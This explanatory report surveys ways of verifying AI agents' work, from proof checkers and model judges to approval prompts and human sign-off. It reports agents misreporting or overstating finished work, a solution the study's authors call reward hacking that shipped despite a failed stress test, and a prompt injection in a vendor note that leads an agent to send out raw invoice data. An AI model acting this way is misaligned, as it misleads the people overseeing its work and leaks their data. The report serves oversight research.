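| Executable test | Software gave the expected result on the inputs tried | The expected results are right and the inputs varied enough | A matching script finds a planted price error |
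| Proof checker | A formal statement follows from its definitions and assumptions | The statement means what its readers think it means | The script flags every difference of more than $5 |
| Model judge | A language model judged that the work meets a requirement | The model saw the relevant evidence and read it correctly | No notice to a supplier admits fault |
| Agent that designs and runs checks | The work passed checks that a model chose | The model chose suitable checks and ran them properly | An agent works out how to test the whole work report |

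Any of these checks can pass bad work or raise a false alarm about good work.

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule compares fields in records, such as amounts, dates and addresses. When it gives a wrong answer, it has usually run as written on a case its author didn't foresee. For example, an order might list 10 boxes at $24 each and the invoice 120 units at $2 each. The company owes $240 either way, but a rule that compares unit prices flags the invoice.

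*Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) tests fixed rules on computer networks. The agents change the settings of routers, the devices that direct traffic. A router can accept a new setting even if the network as a whole doesn't do what the operator wanted, so a separate program collects readings from the routers after each change. Its rules check that each reading came from the right router, answers the right query and is newer than the last change.

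The researchers gave this program nine sound sets of readings and 27 that looked satisfactory but came from the wrong router, contained a swapped record or were out of date. It accepted all nine sound sets and rejected the other 27. A method that checked only the content of the readings accepted the 27 bad sets too. The perfect score mostly confirms that the program follows its rules, because the researchers had written rules against these faults. It doesn't measure how often real networks produce a fault that no rule covers.

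### Executable tests

An executable test runs software on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Some automated tools skip the expected result and only look for crashes, which lets them test a program without information about its purpose. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that logic bugs, in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should behave, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, an accounting program can pay the same invoice twice without crashing.

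Tests with expected results also miss faults. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites research on SWE-bench Verified in which 7.8% of apparently successful patches failed when researchers ran more of the developers' own tests.

#### Independent tests that blocked correct programs

An agent that writes software usually writes tests for it too. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) measured whether independent tests catch more faults. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services from written specifications: one for documents and payments, one for room bookings and one for equipment loans. It built each service five times, for 15 programs in total, and wrote its own tests. In a fresh context, the same model then wrote tests from the specification alone, and added more after reading the code.

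The researchers ran both sets of tests on versions of the services with 46 planted faults. The builder's own tests caught 85.1% of them on average, and the independent tests caught 95.4%. In the payment service, for example, the protection against charging a user twice had to work across all of that user's login sessions. The builder had programmed this correctly but never tested it, so its tests would not have failed if a later change broke it.

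The independent tests also raised many false alarms. All 15 programs passed a separate set of hidden tests, but a rule requiring every independent test to pass before release would have blocked 14 of them. Much of this was due to a bug in the researchers' software, which ran every test without its inputs, so any test that needed inputs failed on every program. With the bug fixed, the rule would still have blocked eight correct programs.

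Only 0.7% to 2.3% of tests were really wrong, depending on the setup, but one wrong test is enough to block a program. If each of 100 tests independently has a 0.7% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 50%. Counting only tests that a reference program passed reduced the number of blocked programs to two. In both cases, a test required the service to accept passwords containing characters that cannot be encoded, and the specification didn't settle whether it should.

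A company usually won't have a reference program, so a person has to decide whether each failed test is the fault of the program or the test. The agent that wrote the program can help. In one run, the agent worked out that tests were failing because they had received no inputs, and it left its correct code unchanged.

Because every program was correct, the study can't show how many faulty programs the independent tests would have stopped. The researchers also tried a tester from another company, GPT-5.5, which caught 85.1% of the planted faults, no more than the builder's own tests. They tried only one such pair of models, so the result could mean that using a different company's model adds nothing or that GPT-5.5 was a weaker tester.

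### Proof checkers

A proof can cover every input of a certain kind, while a test covers only the inputs that someone tried. In a proof language such as Lean, the author writes a statement as code and then a proof of it. A program called the kernel checks each step and accepts the proof only if the statement follows from the definitions and assumptions. The kernel can't check whether the statement means the same thing as the title of the paper or the sentence in an agent's work report.

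Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, illustrates this with two lines of Lean that seem to state Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a solution and the Lean version is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

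This mistake would be found quickly, because nobody could prove the false statement. It's harder to notice a statement that is true but differs from the intended one. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for around 38 of those 290 doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, and its Lean code proves a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily assume it did.

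Even an expert may struggle to read the statement. The company Axiom Math used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that the proof worked, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

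The checker also has to run the proof itself. When Anthropic asked the same author to look at its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the 13 million lines of code exhausted the memory of the author's computer. The author declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which compiled the code.

#### How well models compare a formal statement with the original

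In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) measured how often models accept a formal statement that doesn't match its source. They compared single models with a combination of checks, in which one model compares the formal statement with its source directly and another translates the Lean code back into English for comparison. A program also tries numbers in the formula where possible and looks for empty proofs.

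| Method | Accepted statements that were wrong | Correct statements flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 4.4–15.7% | 8.0–17.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 9.2–31.0% | 0.6–12.1% |
| Combined checks | 1.9–9.2% | 14.7–45.1% |

The ranges cover three collections of statements. When the models judged 16 statements at a time to save effort, they accepted more wrong ones in every collection, up to 35.2%. The combined checks let through the fewest errors but flagged many correct statements, which an expert has to review. Between 30% and 61% of the statements were wrong, so the share of errors among accepted statements would be lower in a collection with fewer wrong statements. Some of the labels were also wrong.

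One theorem shows why a program should check for proofs that rely on contradictory assumptions. The original theorem concerned the points where a certain function equals zero, listed by their distance from the origin. The Lean version required the real parts of the points to increase along the list, which is impossible for a complete list. Any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions, so Lean correctly accepted a proof that established nothing about the function. Every model judge had accepted the statement, but the program caught the error by replacing the conclusion with an arbitrary one and finding that the proof still compiled.

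A proof about the invoices could have a simpler mismatch. Suppose someone proves that the agent's script flags every invoice line that is off by more than $5. An invoice with three lines, each $4 too high, would pass despite being $12 too high in total. If the company's $5 limit applies to the whole invoice, the proof is correct but doesn't establish what the company needs.

#### What a security proof covers

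Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Some of the work uncovered bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, but each guarantee has a precise scope. One kind of proof shows that single-threaded test programs, built from a library for RISC-V chips, can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover multithreaded use, other chips or longer inputs, and it doesn't show that the library calculates the right answer.

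The kernel can also have bugs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) links to reports on two rounds of kernel problems in August 2026. Lean's developers responded by including four more kernels, so users can recheck a proof with independently written programs. One of these has its own proof of consistency, written by Claude under close human supervision. For most work, a misread statement is probably a greater risk than a faulty kernel, and rechecking the proof with all five kernels won't catch a misread statement.

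### Model judges

Many requirements can't be written as a rule or a formal statement, so companies ask a language model whether the work meets them. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 2,458 cases. In each case, a model received one requirement and either a research report or the record of a coding agent's run, and had to say whether the work met the requirement. Two groups of people had labeled every case independently and then resolved their disagreements.

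The researchers scored each model by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of met requirements it marked as met and the share of unmet requirements it marked as unmet. Random guessing would score 50 on this measure.

| | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Research reports | 94.7 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 94.5 |
| Coding runs | 89.4 (GPT-5.4) | 90.5 |

The best models were therefore about as reliable as a single round of human labeling. But the researchers had removed about 6% of the requirements for being ambiguous or impossible to check, so these scores apply only to clear requirements. No model was best at both kinds of work, and overall scores hid weak spots. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83.0 on coding runs but only 72.1 on requirements about tool use.

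A judge can pass a response that violates the requirement it is checking. In one case, a coding agent was instructed never to reveal secret keys or mention that rule. When a user asked for a key, the agent refused and cited the rule. The judge was supposed to check whether the agent kept its instructions private, but it passed the response because the agent had refused to share the key.

A judge that scores near 90 can still raise many false alarms. Suppose an agent met 90 of 100 requirements, and the judge is right 89.4% of the time on both met and unmet ones. The judge will catch about nine of the ten failures but also flag nine or ten of the requirements the agent met, so about half of its warnings will be wrong.

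#### Consistent answers can be consistently wrong

Peng and colleagues found that asking the judge several times and taking the majority answer improved accuracy, although each extra vote helped less. This works when the judge's errors vary between attempts, but often they don't. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini gave matching answers on 97.2% of criteria over eight runs, so a majority vote could have changed few answers.

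In an extreme example from their network study, Zhang and colleagues made four altered versions of each of six sound sets of readings. One version contained an outdated snapshot, one contained the output of a command that wasn't on the approved list, one contained a later reading that contradicted an earlier one, and one presented a monitoring summary as raw router output. All of these defects were visible in the text. Two models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, judged every set three times without knowing which were altered. Both accepted all 24 altered sets, and neither changed its answer on any set across the three rounds.

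A rule-based checker rejected all 24 defective sets and accepted the six sound ones. The researchers had written its rules for those four defects before the test, which gave it a large advantage, and it would miss a fifth kind. The study also used small models and only six original sets, so its result isn't an error rate for model judges in general. FaithDetector caught most unfaithful claims in coding reports, while models reading altered run records did much worse. A rule is still the safer way to look for a defect that someone can describe precisely.

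### Agents that design and run checks

A model judge usually reads what it receives. An agent can also open the delivered files, run the program and invent new tests, but then somebody has to trust the agent's choice of tests. Agent-as-a-Verifier, which Sun and colleagues published in November 2026, limits that trust by dividing the work among six model roles and leaving the verdict to an ordinary program. It works as follows:

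1. Claim graph. A model breaks the agent's answer into claims and links each claim to the ones it relies on. A program ties every reported tool call to its entry in the run record. This happens before any check, so the results can't influence which claims the model lists.
2. Task contract. Another model writes this without seeing the agent's answer, run record or files.
3. Required checks. The same role gives every other claim conditions that should together make it true. It marks whether the run record can settle each condition or whether someone has to examine the delivered files and programs, which Sun and colleagues call the "world". It also marks the condition as required or merely desirable.
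4. Critic. A third model looks for missing or overly strict conditions. The conditions can go through four rounds of attack and repair, and a claim whose conditions still have a known fault stays unverified.
5. Evidence. One model proposes a test for each condition, another runs it, and a third reviews whether the test was suitable and properly done. Evidence from the run record can't settle a condition about the world. A crash or an unfinished review never counts in the agent's favor.
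6. Verdict. A program applies fixed rules to the evidence, so no model can award a pass.

For the final result, the rules give one of five verdicts:

| Verdict | When the program gives it |
|---|---|
| Refuted | Conclusive evidence shows that a required condition fails |
| Verified | Every condition holds on conclusive evidence, and at least some of it comes from the world |
| Supported | Every condition holds, with some evidence from the world, but part of the evidence is limited |
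| Partial | Nothing required fails, but a condition was impossible to check or a desirable one failed |
| Unverified | Anything else, including a result that rests on the run record alone |

Under these rules, the 40 "queued" replies in the invoice agent's run record could not verify that the suppliers received their notices. A mistake in the agent's reasoning doesn't refute the final result. If the agent explained the discrepancies wrongly but corrected the ledger properly, the ledger can still pass.

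#### Results and misses

Sun and colleagues had the system rank five recorded runs of each of 89 computer tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1. The ranking mattered for only 36 tasks, because in the others either every run had passed or none had. The system ranked a successful run first in 30 of the 36. A judge that scored each run using the same model, GPT-5.6-luna, did so in 24. The judge's scores were hard to tell apart, since 77% of them fell between 0.45 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1.

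The advantage may be smaller than it appears from these numbers. The best published version of the score-based judge, which used a different model, reached about 28. Also, when runs tied for first place, a system got credit if any of them had passed. This could favor a system that sorts runs into a few verdicts over one that gives each run a precise score.

The six misses had three causes:

- In two tasks, the system used the agent's own work as the standard and verified a failed run. In a database-recovery task, for example, it checked the contents against the database the agent had repaired.
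- In two tasks, it read a condition too literally and refuted the only successful run. One task named three software packages, and the system objected that the program also imported `sys`, a standard part of Python.
- In two tasks, it couldn't run the decisive check. One of these required an image model that the test environment couldn't run.

The researchers repeated some cases with a stronger model, GPT-5.6-terra. It corrected mistakes on a task about ranking documents but still passed the bad database and flagged `sys`. A person who understands the task would probably avoid both errors, so it's worth having one read the conditions before relying on the verdict.

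The checks are also slow. Each recorded run had taken about three minutes, but certifying it took tens of minutes. In another experiment, an agent that received the verifier's objections while it worked solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with 63 without the verifier. It also solved 11 of 12 mathematics problems, up from 8, and 45 of 50 computer security tasks, up from 37. Working with the verifier took roughly ten times as long. Sun and colleagues ran each task only once per setup and didn't give the plain agent the same amount of computing, so part of the gain may come from the extra computing rather than the method.

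#### A solution that passed the benchmark and failed the task

One of the refuted runs had received full marks from the benchmark. The task was to write fast code that finds an eigenvector of a matrix A, which is a vector v that A only stretches, shrinks or reverses, so that Av = λv for some number λ. The code had to find the λ with the largest absolute value and its eigenvector for matrices up to 10 × 10. The task explicitly required Av and λv to agree within a small tolerance.

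For 2 × 2 matrices with top row (a, b), where b isn't zero, the agent used the shortcut v = (b, λ − a), which is a correct eigenvector in exact arithmetic. The verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one for which the code fails. Its top row, rounded, is (−5.4 × 10²³, −5.4 × 10²³), and its bottom row is (−0.53, 0.93).

Here λ differs from a by less than 1. The computer stores numbers of this size in steps of about 67 million, so it gave λ and a the same value and calculated λ − a as zero. After scaling, the code returned v = (−1, 0). The second entry of Av is 0.53, but the second entry of λv is 0, so Av does not equal λv as required. A different formula for v works on the same matrix, as does the standard software library.

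The benchmark missed the fault because both correctness tests used the same random matrix for each size, with entries of ordinary magnitude. Its speed test ran on 100 more matrices of each size but did not check the answers.

Sun and colleagues call the solution reward hacking, meaning that the agent exploited the grader instead of doing the task. The label may be too harsh, because the shortcut is valid mathematics with a rounding problem that few users would encounter. Still, the agent delivered the code even though its own stress test had reported a failure on a 2 × 2 matrix.

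### Refusing a "done" without evidence

A company can run its checks before it accepts the agent's work. Ng and colleagues call this evidence-gated submission. The harness accepts a task as complete only when the run contains specified items that a program can verify. They distinguish hard evidence, which a program can check without trusting the agent, from soft evidence, such as the agent's explanation of why its fix works. For a code change, the harness could require the changed lines, the command that ran the developers' tests, the test results, and a saved version that links the change to those results.

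Ng and colleagues examined the public documentation of 12 agent systems and found such a gate in only two, GitHub's Copilot coding agent and the benchmark OSWorld. Eleven of the 12 already captured the output of tools, so the data for a gate is often available.

The researchers also reviewed 32 cases in which an AI system reported success but the work was wrong, incomplete or harmful. For each case, they named a piece of evidence that would have stopped someone from accepting the work. This was a citation lookup in eight cases, a captured log in eight, and a test run in seven. They chose the evidence after learning what had gone wrong, which is much easier than choosing it in advance.

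The gate should use evidence from after the agent's last change. Of 45 network runs by Zhang and colleagues, 32 achieved the operator's goal. A method that used only the agent's commands and the routers' immediate replies rejected all 45, because a reply confirming a setting doesn't show that the network works. The gate that collected new readings accepted the 32 successes and rejected the 13 failures.

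A gate also needs a limit on how many times it can send work back, since a faulty check could otherwise keep an agent working on a correct result forever. Sun and colleagues sent their agent back at most three times on two of their benchmarks. After that, the harness could pass the work to a person with the failed checks attached. The harness should avoid showing the agent the tests themselves, because the agent could then write code that does nothing but pass them. Sion and April gave their builder only the input that had failed, what the program did with it, and the requirement the program had broken.

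For the invoices, the harness could reject the agent's report that it is done until three comparisons succeed. Every invoice in the intake log must be on the agent's list, every reported correction must be in the posting journal, and the mail gateway must show a notice to every affected supplier. The harness should fetch these records itself. The first comparison would have sent the agent back for the 30 invoices it never opened, and the last would have revealed the two missing notices. None of them would have found the six discrepancies the agent overlooked. These checks would also have run too late to stop the three corrections above $5,000, which the agent had already posted.

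## What people must attest to, and how well they do it

If the company asks its finance manager to sign off on the invoice reconciliation, the manager might sign because the finance department uses the agent and someone there has to answer for the result. Or the manager might sign after comparing the 40 corrections with the orders and delivery records. Someone who sees only the signature can't tell which happened.

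### Representations and attestations

In a representation, the party responsible for the work states in writing that a claim is true. In an attestation, a named person examines evidence for a claim and signs a conclusion about it. Both identify someone who vouches for the claim, but a representation does not rest on an examination.

Auditors collect representations from a company's managers in every audit. Under the PCAOB's standard on these statements (now AS 2805), they are part of the evidence but "not a substitute" for the procedures an auditor needs to form an opinion. For example, the auditor tests the company's records to see whether it has properly disclosed its transactions with related parties. Even if the tests find nothing wrong, the PCAOB has the auditor obtain a written statement that management knows of no undisclosed transactions of this kind.

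The finance manager could usefully state in writing that, as far as they know, nobody else used the agent's account on April 6, since a checker would struggle to prove that from the records. A statement that the 40 corrections are in the ledger would add very little, because the posting journal already shows them.

The agent's work report is neither a representation nor an attestation. The agent can't be held accountable for the work, since nobody can fine, sue or dismiss an agent, and no named person examined anything before the report appeared. Having the agent add "I certify that this is correct" would not make it either one. If the finance manager forwards the report under the manager's own name, it becomes a representation, but there is no more evidence for it than before.

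### Which claims need a person

A machine can settle a claim if three conditions hold:

- The criterion is fixed. Otherwise, whoever wrote the program has decided what the claim means.
- An independent record exists. Without one, the agent's log may omit the very event that would make the claim false.
- Somebody has measured how often the check is wrong on similar work. Otherwise, nobody knows how much a pass is worth.

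When a condition fails, a person can sometimes help by supplying a missing criterion or rechecking a sample to measure the error rate. But they can't replace a missing record, so a claim that lacks one stays "undecidable".

A person must also make the decisions that no record contains. Someone has to say what the request meant, judge quality and estimates, accept any remaining risk, and take responsibility. Sion and April argue that the agent that built the software cannot also approve the acceptance conditions or accept an unverified risk, because it would then be certifying itself.

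| Category | A machine can settle | A person must decide | Nobody can settle from the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Whether the journal holds the 40 postings | Whether a cited source supports what the agent wrote | Whether an action that left no trace took place |
| Completeness | Whether every invoice in the intake log is on the agent's list | Which invoices the request covers, and whether to accept that some discrepancies remain unfound | How many discrepancies every search missed |
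| Valuation | Whether the corrections total $84,000 | Whether the notices are clear, and whether March was a typical month | What the corrections will save next year |
| Rights and obligations | Whether every posting above $5,000 has an approval | What a vague permission covers, and who bears a loss | What an approver read and understood |
| Presentation | Whether the report lists every change in the journal | Whether "reconciled" gives a fair picture of the work | How a future reader will take an ambiguous phrase |

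Claims can move between columns. Once the company defines "reconciled" as a match on price and quantity within $5, a program can test much of what the word implies. Next year's savings can be measured once the year is over. Until then, nobody should attest that the savings will reach a certain figure, although someone could attest that the estimate is reasonable.

### Four points where a person decides

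Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, propose a way to check research results that AI produces in bulk. Software does most of the checking, and a person decides at four fixed points. They designed the framework for any field, although they have built tools for it only in mathematics and statistics. For the invoices, it would work as follows:

1. Before the run, the person states the claims, the acceptance conditions, and any interpretation that the software must not choose for itself. The company would say here which invoices count as March invoices.
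2. After the tools have run, the person reviews the interpretations they used. The company would confirm that the $84,000 means the sum of all the errors and not the net amount.
3. After an audit has compared each check with the claim it was supposed to test, the person decides what to do about every mismatch. The options are to try again, accept the mismatch and label it, approve a changed claim, or stop with a negative verdict. For the 30 unopened invoices, the company could send the agent back or openly narrow the claim to 1,200 invoices.
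4. At the end, the person accepts or rejects the verdicts and confirms the record of which decisions came from the person and which from the AI.

Eigner and colleagues demonstrate the second point with the claim that the largest value of the function xe⁻ˣ, for x ≥ 0, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.36788, so the claim is false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded. Their software tested both readings, and the proof assistant Lean refuted the exact one and proved the rounded one. Only the author can say which reading the author intended.

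The framework also suggests that reviewers with limited time start with claims that have two possible readings, that tools disagree on, or that produce inconclusive results. The researchers warn that if every tool misreads a claim in the same way, the claim will appear to have no problems, and only someone who knows what was meant will notice the mistake.

Only the software stage was run, on two short claims, and one AI model wrote the input for all three tools. The framework is therefore a reasoned proposal about where to ask people for decisions, without evidence on how well they make them.

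### What auditors and lawyers must do

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) is for UK audit firms that build AI tools, but much of it applies to anyone who relies on an agent. The FRC wants reviewers to be competent to spot the likely errors, which may require a specialist. Reviewers should consider whether the output is complete, accurate, consistent and suitable for its intended use, and whether it fits what they know about the company. They may also need to form their own view first, for example by reading the source documents behind a summary.

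For agents, the FRC adds control points, where a person reviews intermediate work or authorizes the next action. It counts the person's decision there as another possible source of error, because the person may not understand the task or may trust the tool too readily.

A correct output can also mislead someone who misunderstands its scope. In one of the FRC's examples, an AI tool finds and summarizes the lease clauses in a set of contracts. An auditor mistakes this for a summary of the entire contracts and never looks for other obligations in them. Similarly, a reviewer of the invoices could assume that a list of price differences also covers duplicate invoices.

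COSO wants every AI tool to have a named owner. The owner can make a representation about the tool's work, but needs to examine evidence before attesting to it.

Lawyers can already be penalized for signing AI-assisted work that they haven't reviewed. New York's courts adopted a policy, Part 161, effective June 1, 2026, which includes a model rule that judges may apply in their courts. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) explains that the rule requires anyone who files a document written with AI to "carefully review" it and make sure that it cites no invented cases. The signature certifies that the review took place, and the court may impose sanctions if it didn't. The rule also binds people who represent themselves, who are often the least able to check a legal argument.

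This signature is closer to a representation than to an attestation. The signer takes personal responsibility and states that a review happened, but doesn't have to record what the review covered. The Linux kernel's sign-off line also makes a person responsible without showing where the code came from.

Penalties give lawyers a reason to check, but no information about where a tool is likely to fail. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a lawyer filed documents with invented material even though the law firm's written policy required independent verification. Williams points out that the policy didn't specify how much verification the tool and the task required. Courts and bar associations ask for error rates that nobody has measured. Without those rates, they prescribe training, checklists and careful review.

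Even a careful reviewer can miss what a document leaves out. A lawyer can look up every case that a brief cites, but the brief doesn't show which controlling case it omits. To find that case, the lawyer has to redo the research, just as the invoice checker needed another list to find the 30 missing invoices.

### How well people review agents' work

Many agents ask for permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of these prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts entirely.

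Most commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding project and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. A classifier, a program that labels each command as safe or dangerous, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

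Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with the classifier. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the classifier blocks safe ones. But a gap this large is unlikely to come entirely from the setup. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems.

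People did better, though still not well, in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). When a prompt showed an action that went beyond what the agent should do, participants approved it 40% to 67% of the time, depending on the permission system. Participants who had written their own permission policies had the highest approval rate. Those policies sent only some actions to a prompt, so the study can't show that writing a policy makes people less careful.

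*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script could contain anything.

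#### Reviewing finished work

People also miss errors when they review a finished task. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 12 employees of a large technology company using a web-browsing agent. In one task, the agent had to calculate a family's savings from buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. One participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it".

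*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, reports that some treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. METR's study of AI-written patches showed why that is a mistake.

#### Automation bias and time pressure

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) measured it among 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates. The AI improved their performance overall, but about 7% of the time, wrong AI advice led them to overturn a correct initial estimate.

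The experts had limited time for half of the images. Time pressure didn't make automation bias more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger, because the experts relied more on the AI. More experienced experts relied on it less. The AI in this study suggested a single number, and reviewing a long agent run may be harder.

Time pressure can also prevent a proper review. Some participants in *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026), a study of programming competitions, preferred to check AI-written code in small pieces. As the deadline approached, they accepted larger pieces with less scrutiny. A company that wants a real review of its invoices should therefore schedule time for it before the books close.

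### Would better models make the person unnecessary?

Given these results, a company could reasonably ask why it should keep a person in the process, and evidence from medicine adds to the case for removing one. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes randomized trials in which doctors worked with a language model. In one, GPT-4 did well on its own but didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In two others, including one from 2026, the AI helped doctors, but doctors with AI didn't clearly outperform the AI alone. Adding a person to a good model may therefore do little to improve accuracy.

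This argument is strong for claims that have a right answer. If a program catches more dangerous commands than people do, and its false alarms are tolerable, the company should use the program. Better models will probably also take over many tasks in the table's third column, such as judging whether a source supports a statement. Once a model's error rate on that task is known and low enough, having a person repeat every judgment would mostly waste time.

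Other decisions depend on what somebody wants. If the company hasn't decided whether "March invoices" means invoices dated or received in March, no model can find the answer in the company's records. A good model could ask, or predict what the company would choose, but someone still has to say whether the prediction is what the company wants. People's wishes also change as they see the results. One participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study asked for all of a website's tuna appetizers, noticed that the agent had found five of the six, and considered that "probably good enough".

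A company can also delegate decisions to accept risk, within limits. It already does this when it ignores differences of up to $5, and it could let a trusted agent write off up to $500. Someone at the company would have to set that limit, and the company would bear the losses. A more capable agent still has no money to pay damages and no professional license to lose. Legislators could assign liability differently, but that would be a political decision and wouldn't follow from better test scores.

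So better models should leave people with fewer decisions to make, most of them before the work starts. But the FRC mentions that using AI may erode a firm's human expertise over time, and someone who no longer reconciles invoices may become worse at judging what a good reconciliation looks like.

### Displays that make review easier

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better approval prompt leads to better decisions. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A malicious instruction hidden in a vendor's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so an ordinary prompt gives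 the reviewer no reason to refuse.

Eighty volunteers, assigned to four displays, each decided on 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. The fullest display quoted those instructions, listed the exact file and recipient, and stated the connection in a sentence: "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." It also linked that sentence to the recorded events. A separate monitor supplied the facts without relying on the agent's account.

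| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact tool, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The same, plus the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

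Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The last two displays contained the same facts, and it was uncertain whether organizing them helped. After adjustment, the organized display had an estimated 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on several earlier steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each display. Half of all the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had more reason to stay alert than someone who sees one bad request in a thousand.

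Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Hossain and colleagues also used their monitor to block actions automatically, which cut the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%. For a clear rule such as "summary totals only", a company should probably use both automatic blocking and the display.

#### Requirements instead of a story

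People reviewing finished work seem to notice wrong answers more often with a list of requirements than with an account of the process. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three summaries of an agent's run. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized this 39% of the time with a flowchart of the steps, 52% with a cited explanation, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

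The researchers then built a new interface around requirements and assumptions and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors faster with the new interface, but their overall accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people using the old interface were. A clearer display can therefore make reviewers more confident in a bad approval, so a company should measure whether reviewers catch planted errors with a new display before adopting it.

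#### From a claim to its evidence

To check one claim, a reviewer may have to search hundreds of log entries. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system of the same name that links each claim to its evidence. A program first copies the agent's messages, tool calls and results without interpreting them. A model then groups these records into pieces of work and adds labeled links, such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports". The reviewer starts from a claim, follows the links to the relevant files and tests, and opens the original records.

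In one of their examples, an agent added a function to a programming library and its tests passed. The agent then noticed that the function mishandled missing nodes, fixed this and ran another test. In its final report it mentioned one passing run, but the graph showed which behavior each test covered. For the invoices, a graph like this could link the $84,000 to the agent's list of amounts, where a reviewer would have a better chance of spotting the credit note that appears twice.

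Kim, Miao and Liu present two examples and no user study, so it is unknown whether LEDGER helps people catch more errors. The model can also draw a wrong link, so LEDGER keeps the original records visible. Since those records come from the harness, the graph can't show an action that the harness didn't record.

A related system does have measured results, but for AI monitors rather than people. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight models could find decisions that a user would want to check, such as an agent's choice to delete saved data while cleaning up. They gave the models records of real programming sessions, each ending before the user objected to such a decision. Organizing the record as a graph improved seven of the eight models' scores for identifying the decision, but none scored above 0.52 out of 1. A monitor like this could suggest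 what to show a reviewer, but would miss many important decisions.

#### Deciding before seeing the answer

*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record their own estimate before they see the AI's. They would then state how far they agree with the AI, what evidence only one of them used, and where its reasoning differs from theirs, and finish by signing a conclusion. Nobody has validated these questions. Recording an estimate first lets someone else see how far the AI moved the reviewer, but it doesn't remove the AI's influence. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, the AI's suggestion had nearly as much weight in the final answer as the expert's own earlier estimate.

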